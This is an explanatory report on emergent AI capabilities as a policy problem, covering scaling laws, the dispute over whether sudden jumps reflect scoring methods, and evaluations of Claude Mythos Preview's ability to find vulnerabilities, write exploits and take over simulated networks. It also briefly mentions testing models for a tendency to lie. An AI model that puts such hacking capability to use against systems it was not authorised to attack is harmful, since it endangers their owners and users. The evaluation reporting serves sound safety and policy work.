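# Emergent AI capabilities as an international policy problem

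## What "emergent capability" means

Emergent capabilities are abilities that an artificial intelligence (AI) model develops without being specifically trained for them, or that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Many are harmless, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian. Others are dangerous capabilities, which could cause large-scale harm if somebody misused them or if the model acted on them unprompted. Examples include finding and exploiting flaws in software, and guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A few companies in a few countries build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, but people almost everywhere use them. An unexpected capability in one company's model can therefore become a security problem for governments that had no say in the model's development.

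Physicists, machine-learning researchers and legislators do not all mean the same thing by "emergent". The differences matter in practice because a rule that guards against one kind of surprise can be useless against another.

### How a model gets its abilities

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight to make the right token slightly more likely, and the training program repeats this over an enormous body of text. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers specify how the network learns, not how it should produce any particular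 result. They find out what it can do by testing it after training.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good responses. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model. A model is "open-weight" if anyone may download its weights.

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. As compute grows, the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve that researchers can fit with a formula called a scaling law. The simplest form is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to earlier models. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would reduce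 the loss by about 11%. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer who can forecast that the next model's loss will be a tenth lower still does not know whether the model will be able to add, translate or write a working computer virus. Researchers measure particular abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores often change much less smoothly than the loss.

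Discussing emergent capabilities also requires distinguishing a capability (what a model is able to do) from a tendency (what it is inclined to do). *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses lying as an example. Suppose testers run a hundred trials designed to bring out lies. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but finding none would show only that it did not lie in those trials. The number of lies is evidence of the model's tendency to lie, at least under the test conditions. Misuse requires only the capability, since a person supplies the intention, but unprompted harm requires the tendency as well.

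### From physics to language models

The philosopher George Henry Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1877, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The term's modern use owes more to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay that does not contain the word. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear".

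One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid, and its nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed a still heavier one flip at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. The same quantum mechanics governs all these molecules, but the difference in size has become a difference in kind. Superconductivity, his larger example, went unexplained for 30 years after physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed.

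In physics, emergence need not be sudden or surprising, although Anderson was interested in sharp transitions in very large systems. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but in McKenzie's judgement nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for it.

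Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, took the general idea of emergence from Anderson by way of the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and narrowed it for machine learning. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending a scaling law from small models. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near random guessing until the model reaches some threshold of scale, then rises well above random.

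CSET points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the rest of the paper makes clear that Wei and colleagues meant both. Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on which models are compared. On 14 tasks where two models with 137 and 175 billion weights scored near chance, a version of Google's PaLM model with only 62 billion did better than chance, perhaps because of better training data. The threshold at which an ability appears therefore applies only to a particular family of models at a particular date. An ability that first appears in a giant model may later appear in one small enough to escape any rule based on size.

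### Four senses that policy documents run together

Even researchers use the term loosely. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) lists at least four meanings, including "a property that the model learned from the pre-training data", which means only that training worked. Policy documents use their own mix of meanings, four of which need to be distinguished.

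An ability may appear suddenly as models get larger. The standard example is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Three points give only a rough idea of the curve, and Rogers and Luccioni suspect that models of intermediate size would show a smooth rise. Researchers also dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way they score the answers.

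An ability may also be called emergent if nobody aimed at it in training. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, although it was not a chess program. Rogers and Luccioni don't find this mysterious, because people have posted so many chess games on the web. An ability that nobody aimed at may still have a basis in the training text. Showing that it has none is very hard, because someone would have to search the text for everything resembling the ability. Companies mostly keep their data secret, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate search method even for models whose data is open. The workable definition is therefore an ability that the developers did not aim for.

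The term can also describe an ability that nobody foresaw. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Its developers, the people best placed to predict what would help, suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, more scale was enough. PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but 540 billion weights and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, beat chance.

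No one can prove that nobody foresaw an ability, but one can check whether informed forecasters missed it. Forecasters can also improve. CSET reports that researchers who were asked in 2021 to predict language models' 2022 scores guessed far too low on some tasks, and that their forecasts a year later were much more accurate.

Finally, a capability may be present when a company releases a model but be discovered only later. In the best-known case, researchers found after GPT-3's release that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made the model much better at multi-step problems, without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning a released model does change its weights, while connecting it to a search engine or a calculator leaves them unchanged but adds to the system around the model. All three methods can give users capabilities that the developers did not test, but only the prompt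 reveals a capability the model already had.

A capability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, without any training specific to that quiz. Nobody had aimed for this result, but Wei and colleagues don't call the ability emergent, because scores rose smoothly and predictably with scale. The ability to follow written instructions was deliberately trained, but it appeared suddenly with scale. Google researchers fine-tuned models to do this and found that the fine-tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse and helped only those with 68 billion or more. (Another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.) Step-by-step reasoning was discovered late and, in the early experiments, helped only models trained with around 10^23 FLOP or more. The same questions arise, with much more at stake,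 over the hacking capability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic.

### Whether the word is deserved

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think most of these uses leave out what defines emergence. Their main example is a fluid, which can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule or by a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The second description is far shorter and still predicts what the fluid will do, so the molecular detail is unnecessary. They call moving from the first description to the second coarse-graining, and they think emergence requires it. An unexpected score or a sudden jump on a benchmark is not enough.

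They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- adding more components produces a new internal organisation that permits a simpler description
- the system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and again a new description fits
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them
- it finds a small internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities
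- it can carry what it acquired on one task over to different tasks

Meeting the criteria on the list requires evidence from inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues require this because structure arises differently in a language model than in a fluid. Water molecules are simple and alike, yet together they produce complicated behaviour ("knowledge-out"). A language model takes in a vast record of human knowledge, and training adjusts each of its weights individually ("knowledge-in"). Complicated behaviour is therefore less remarkable in a language model, and the case for emergence weakens as the training text covers more of the world.

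The most suggestive evidence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss doesn't involve an increase in scale. Researchers trained a network, OthelloGPT, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appeared to form an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about calling this emergence, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which is not a compact model, and the evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves was weak. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and say that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it.

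Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but nobody calls it intelligent. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, by analogy, as physicists do when they apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. In 2025 they judged that language models showed emergent capability at best. Later successes on harder problems do not by themselves demonstrate emergent intelligence, because the criterion is how few ideas a model needs rather than how difficult the problems are.

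The distinction matters less to a government than to its proponents. A model that finds security holes by clumsy brute force endangers a hospital's computers as much as one that finds them elegantly. The proponents' demand to look inside the network is more useful in practice. If researchers could identify the internal mechanism behind a skill, inspectors could look for that mechanism instead of relying only on test scores.

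In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends the word "emergent", though he agrees that definitions based on scale or sudden jumps are too superficial. He argues that if people had only ever built very large models, nobody would have seen a small model fail, so no ability would count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, even though the networks would be the same. Havlík instead locates emergence in the relation between the network and its parts. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, yet no one can derive what the whole network will be able to do from a description of its neurons, so one has to train it to find out. To show how sensitive training is, he cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10^−10 can alter the outcome as much as choosing a whole new set of starting weights.

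The argument is sound, but it defines emergence too broadly to single out the abilities a government should worry about. If an ability is emergent whenever nobody can derive it from individual neurons, then every ability of every large network is emergent, including correct spelling. CSET accepts that consequence and calls emergence the rule in deep learning. Havlík's point still matters for oversight, because it implies that an inspector who has read the training code and a description of the data does not yet know what the model can do.

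### How the idea entered policy

In July 2023, two dozen authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It uses the term "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" for the possibility that a model will acquire a dangerous ability that nobody predicted and nobody notices, either during development or after the public starts using it. The paper also identifies two other problems, the difficulty of keeping a released model from causing harm and the speed with which models spread.

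Their case drew on all four senses. They cited arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi as abilities that appeared suddenly. They also noted that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, that there were too many possible tasks to test them all, and that users kept finding prompts that drew more out of a model than its developers expected. Many rules apply to AI in particular settings, such as policing or power grids. But if a general-purpose model may have a dangerous capability that no one has noticed, and anybody may end up using it, supervising a few sensitive sectors will not catch it. They therefore wanted oversight to begin during development and to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not only those known to have them. They suggested initially identifying such models by a very large amount of training compute, and estimated that 10^26 FLOP would exceed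 the amount used for any model then in existence.

Other policy writing simplified the idea. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) defined emergence by suddenness alone, comparing it to boiling water and the "flashover" of a burning room. A 2023 GZERO Media commentary predicted that "unexpected capabilities will emerge" with each tenfold increase in computing power, which combines suddenness with surprise. In *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, the Institute for Law & AI cited AI's tendency to develop unexpected capabilities as a reason for American courts to defer to expert agencies.

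Confusing the different senses of "emergent" has already misled members of the US Congress. In 2023, researchers at Stanford argued that the sudden jumps in ability were a product of the scoring method. According to CSET, the House Science Committee then wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" the paper by Wei and colleagues. At most, the Stanford result shows that the abilities did not appear suddenly. An ability that improves smoothly can still be one that developers did not aim for, forecasters did not expect and testers did not think to measure.

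Each sense of "emergent" matters for a different decision. How suddenly dangerous skills appear determines how much warning regulators get. If the skills grow gradually, a regulator can track them from one model to the next and act before they become serious. If they appear abruptly, tests on the previous model offer little reassurance about its successor.

Whether a developer intended a capability matters for responsibility and disclosure. Anderljung and colleagues observe that existing law applies fairly easily to someone who deliberately builds a narrow system to design toxic compounds, because the intention is plain. The maker of a general-purpose model that happens to have the same skill had no such intention, and asking that company what it is trying to build will not reveal the skill.

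Whether a capability is unexpected depends on the observer, and this affects who can prepare for it. A company may foresee a capability months ahead while foreign governments do not, and those governments lose time they could have used to repair vulnerable systems. Better forecasting would not help them unless someone shared the forecast.

Late discovery is probably the most awkward of the four for a government, and the one that depends least on how the debate about sudden jumps is resolved. Testing before release cannot settle what a model can do if a new prompt can bring out an untested ability a year later. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it when that happens, but not once the weights are public. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators may not know how important it was to keep a model from spreading until someone has already released, reproduced or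 stolen it.

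## Whether capabilities appear suddenly or only seem to

The dispute over whether language models really gain skills in jumps began with graphs that researchers drew between 2020 and 2022.

### The first jumps

OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 and smaller versions of it ten small arithmetic tests without training them for the tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a "significant jump" in performance between the version with 13 billion weights and the full model with 175 billion. The full model was reliable on two-digit sums, usually right on three-digit sums, and right only some of the time on four- and five-digit sums.

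In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared the smooth scaling laws for loss with the leap in three-digit addition, from 8% right to 80% between those two versions. They also cited results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Their third example was a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very little progress over the previous hundredfold increase.

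Ganguli and colleagues explain that a model can improve abruptly at one skill while its average loss falls gradually, for the same reason that a single day's weather is harder to forecast than the seasonal average.

Wei and colleagues then gathered dozens of such curves. The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities first appeared.

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights |
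|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the working | LaMDA (Google) | 9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to questions that invite common errors | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
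| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The compute needed grows by a factor of nearly 30,000 from the top row to the bottom, so no single amount of compute marks the point where new abilities begin. On the same arithmetic test, LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP, roughly four times as much as GPT-3.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a different explanation, which starts from the scaling law. Suppose a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so this probability, p = exp(−loss), rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and the test gives a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent,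 the chance of a point is p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

From top to bottom, the model's accuracy on single tokens rises by about 24%, but its exam score rises more than eightfold. Counting wrong tokens instead would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues use a slightly more general count, the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. This distance is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

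The independence assumption is false, as they admit, because a model that gets one digit wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. But the formula still fits the broad pattern. It explains, for instance, why GPT-3 did worse on longer sums.

Small tests make the illusion stronger. A model that gets each token right half the time (p = 0.5) gets a ten-token answer exactly right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will score zero nine times out of ten, and an observer will conclude that it cannot do the task. Large gaps in size between models add to the problem. In early 2023 OpenAI sold access to four GPT-3 models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights. Because there was no model between the last two, an improvement anywhere in that range looks like a sudden jump.

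Multiple-choice tests have a cut-off even though they don't require long answers. The model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so with two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% takes the score from zero to full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the more general point that when a hidden score improves gradually, the pass rate can still rise sharply if many answers lie just below the pass mark. Averaging easy and hard questions can also create a threshold that neither group shows on its own.

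Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 paper that exact-match scoring could disguise steady progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was improving while their scores stayed flat. They still thought the explanation incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose among given answers. They also could not use the improving loss to predict when scores would take off. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on multiple-choice tasks to the cut-off in how those tasks are marked, but predicting when a jump will occur is still a problem.

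### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They changed only how the answers were scored. With exact-match scoring, performance jumped at larger model sizes on answers of four or five digits. With token edit distance, which gives partial credit, the same answers improved smoothly as the models grew. On larger tests, even the smallest model beat chance on exact matches. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly in line with p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

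For most of the models it covers, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relies on published scores. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred ways of scoring, and at most five of these showed a jump. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice marking disappeared when the paper rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the true answer.

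The researchers also produced sudden jumps on purpose in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error shrank steadily as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs rebuilt to within a chosen error, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

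Some jumps may be plain luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, a few combinations will look like jumps by chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million. Their own figures multiply out to about 88,000, which is still plenty.)

The case that scoring creates the jumps is convincing for arithmetic, where only the scoring changed. It is weaker elsewhere, because the image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not what caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and they state that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he suggested that people could perhaps "put that particular concern about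 AI to bed". Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

The most direct reply came from China, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by Du, Zeng and colleagues. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against each model's training loss rather than its size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

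On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, every model performed no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, when scores began to climb.

Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring method caused this threshold. They rescored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the right option, which has no cut-off, and the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the threshold. However, a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A weak model that confidently picks wrong answers does worse, and can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident. No model did better than 0.75 before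 the threshold, so the smooth improvement was not evidence of knowledge. A similar effect may explain LaMDA's smooth Brier curves, although nobody has shown this.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that the jump remained on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they scored by probability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same moment in small models. These measures describe the text a model writes and are far removed from dangerous skills.

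Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat and then rise gradually rather than suddenly. Once a model is on the rising part of the curve, forecasting the next model's score is fairly easy. On the flat part, the score can't be used to tell how far away the rise is, and finer scoring didn't help on these exams.

A regulator also can't just adopt a loss of 2.2 as a warning line. Loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the developer splits words into tokens, so companies with different data cannot compare their figures directly. A limit on model size would not be an adequate substitute, because a smaller model can reach the same loss if its developer trains it on more text.

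### Differences between training runs

Almost every graph in this dispute shows one trained model at each size. But training is partly random, and a number called the seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if someone repeated the training many times with different seeds.

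In one study, researchers trained small models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had failed almost completely, with few in between. Depending on the seed, performance could therefore jump suddenly or rise steadily as model size increased, but the share of runs that succeeded changed gradually.

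So an individual model may really jump from failure to success while the odds of success improve smoothly. To rule out an effect of the scoring, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the model's largest loss on any one token of the answer, a measure without a cut-off. The runs still fell into two groups. One change was abrupt, in that no run succeeded below a minimum size, but some did as soon as models reached three layers in depth, or two "attention heads" (parallel processing units) in width. Most runs still failed at that size, so a researcher who trained only one model would probably have put the threshold much too high.

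Repeating the experiment with a large language model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues ran a partial version. They took the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, erased its final layers, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, below random guessing, because the models did not produce answers in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, they all reached about the level of guessing or better. A version three times as large did so in every run at only 10%. Much of the jump therefore came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, with knowledge of the subjects playing a smaller part.

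In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%, although they had the same design and training data as the others.

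These models are small, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether the same thing happens. If it does, every frontier model is one draw from a range of possible outcomes. Two laboratories in different countries could follow the same training recipe and produce models with different skills, and a clean test result for one model would be weak evidence about the other.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

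Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to predict where the flat part of the curve would end while every available model was still on it. They used the fact that fine-tuning models on a task makes performance start to rise in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples make the rise start in even weaker ones.

Their method has four steps:

1. Take a series of weak models, or snapshots saved during the training of a single model, that all perform at chance on the task.
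2. Fine-tune each of them on different amounts of example data, often only a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, D, estimate the loss at which scores start to rise. Snell and colleagues model this point as E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C, with k, α and C fitted to the results.
4. Extend that curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should manage the task without any fine-tuning.

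The researchers tested this on four benchmarks where they already knew the loss at which the rise began, and their predictions were within 0.1 of it each time. In the best cases, they could predict the rise for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the ones they had used.

A factor of four is useful but not large. GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, and PaLM passed it with about eight times the compute. The method also needs training examples and works only for a task chosen in advance. To forecast a skill such as attacking computer networks, researchers would have to collect examples of successful attacks and train a weaker model on them, which a government would want done in very few places.

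Developers more often try to extend a trend from small models, but these trends are unreliable for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. Among the other 61%, some scores jumped suddenly, while others fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

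The trend for a task can also depend on who measures it. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the results differed for three. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores followed a clean curve while the other's went up and down, perhaps because the groups had set up the test differently (one offered fewer answer choices). On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend, but only because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may fix some of these problems, just as they made neural networks, once notoriously difficult to train, easier to train.

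The methods had made some progress by late 2026. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with only 4 million weights, which a single graphics processor can train in under an hour. Earlier researchers had missed this because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. No law was visible when each model size was tested with 4 or 16 combinations of settings, and an accurate one required 256. A university or a government testing body could afford these experiments. But small errors still multiply when researchers extend the curve to much larger models, and forecasting a model's loss is not yet enough to forecast its skills.

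They link loss to skills through an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. Du and colleagues had found much the same. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could at least check whether a new design had changed anything important, though it still wouldn't know in advance which skills a lower loss would bring. Zhao and colleagues' results don't fit this rule well. Across their 80 runs, the training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but the MMLU results fell into two groups. The rule may hold on average but fail for skills that a model either learns or doesn't.

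### What a smooth curve is worth to a government

Schaeffer and colleagues could plot GPT-3's arithmetic performance as a smooth curve because they knew to test arithmetic and had the correct answers for comparison. Gradual improvement in a skill gives no warning if nobody is testing for it.

Even with the right test, partial credit may be the wrong measure of danger. Snell and colleagues point out that in many settings that matter for policy, the measure of interest may be all-or-nothing. For example, an intrusion into a computer network might take ten steps, each of which has to work, so a model that completes only nine has not broken in. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 60%. The harm depends on that overall chance, so the steep rise reflects a real increase in danger.

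A tester who measures each step separately will see reliability rising while complete attacks are still rare, and can use the same calculation to estimate when they will become common. The estimate will be rough, because the steps are not independent and a capable model may recover from a failed step by finding another way.

Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds in 11% of attempts scores poorly on a test that allows one try, but if it can make 20 independent attempts and nothing stops it after a failure, it will succeed at least once about 90% of the time. A model can therefore be dangerous for crimes that allow repeated attempts well before its test score looks alarming. The single-try score is a better guide for acts that allow only one attempt.

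All these curves plot skill against compute or loss, but governments see progress over time. A developer that trains its next model with ten times the compute moves a long way along the curve at once, and outsiders see nothing between the two releases. Ten-step reliability could go from 11% to 60% from one product to the next without any break in the underlying trend. Developers save snapshots during training that capture the points in between, and Snell and colleagues used such snapshots from an openly published model to fill in their curves. For a closed frontier model, only the company has the snapshots, so a foreign government will see that part of the curve only if the company, or the government that oversees it, decides to share it.

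## The hacking capability of Claude Mythos Preview, and whether it emerged

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group of companies and software maintainers so that they could fix their programs before other developers produced equally capable models. The announcement made emergent capabilities a practical problem for governments.

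Breaking into a system through a software flaw takes two skills. An attacker first has to find a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a program that an outsider could use. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which uses that mistake to do something the owner never allowed, such as running the attacker's own code. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, and much of the disagreement over Mythos Preview comes from treating them as a single skill.

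### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published a technical account with the announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which states: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It attributes the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same task and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

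According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, the testers supplied 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and the model had five tries at each. That makes 250 trials, so the success rate was about 72%. The target was a stand-in for Firefox that lacked the browser's sandbox (the barrier that confines a web page's code) and its other outer defences.

Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Overall, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably. The number of bugs used (four against one) describes the range of the improvement better than the number of successes (181 against 2), which mostly measures how reliably the model repeats a success.

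In a second experiment covering far more software, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program).

| Severity of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 in total |
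| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | None | 10 |

The number of basic crashes roughly doubled, and cases of complete control rose from zero to ten. Ten in 7,000 entry points is a low rate, but each entry point got only one run.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. They add that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The risk of misuse depends a great deal on whether non-experts can use the model's hacking skill, but these examples are anecdotes rather than results from a controlled trial.

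### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview before its release. On AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. Because each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an attacker must work through machine by machine. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

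According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site where computers run physical equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

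In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, the difference could be luck. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version since 7 April, so AISI's first published results were for a weaker model than the one already in use.

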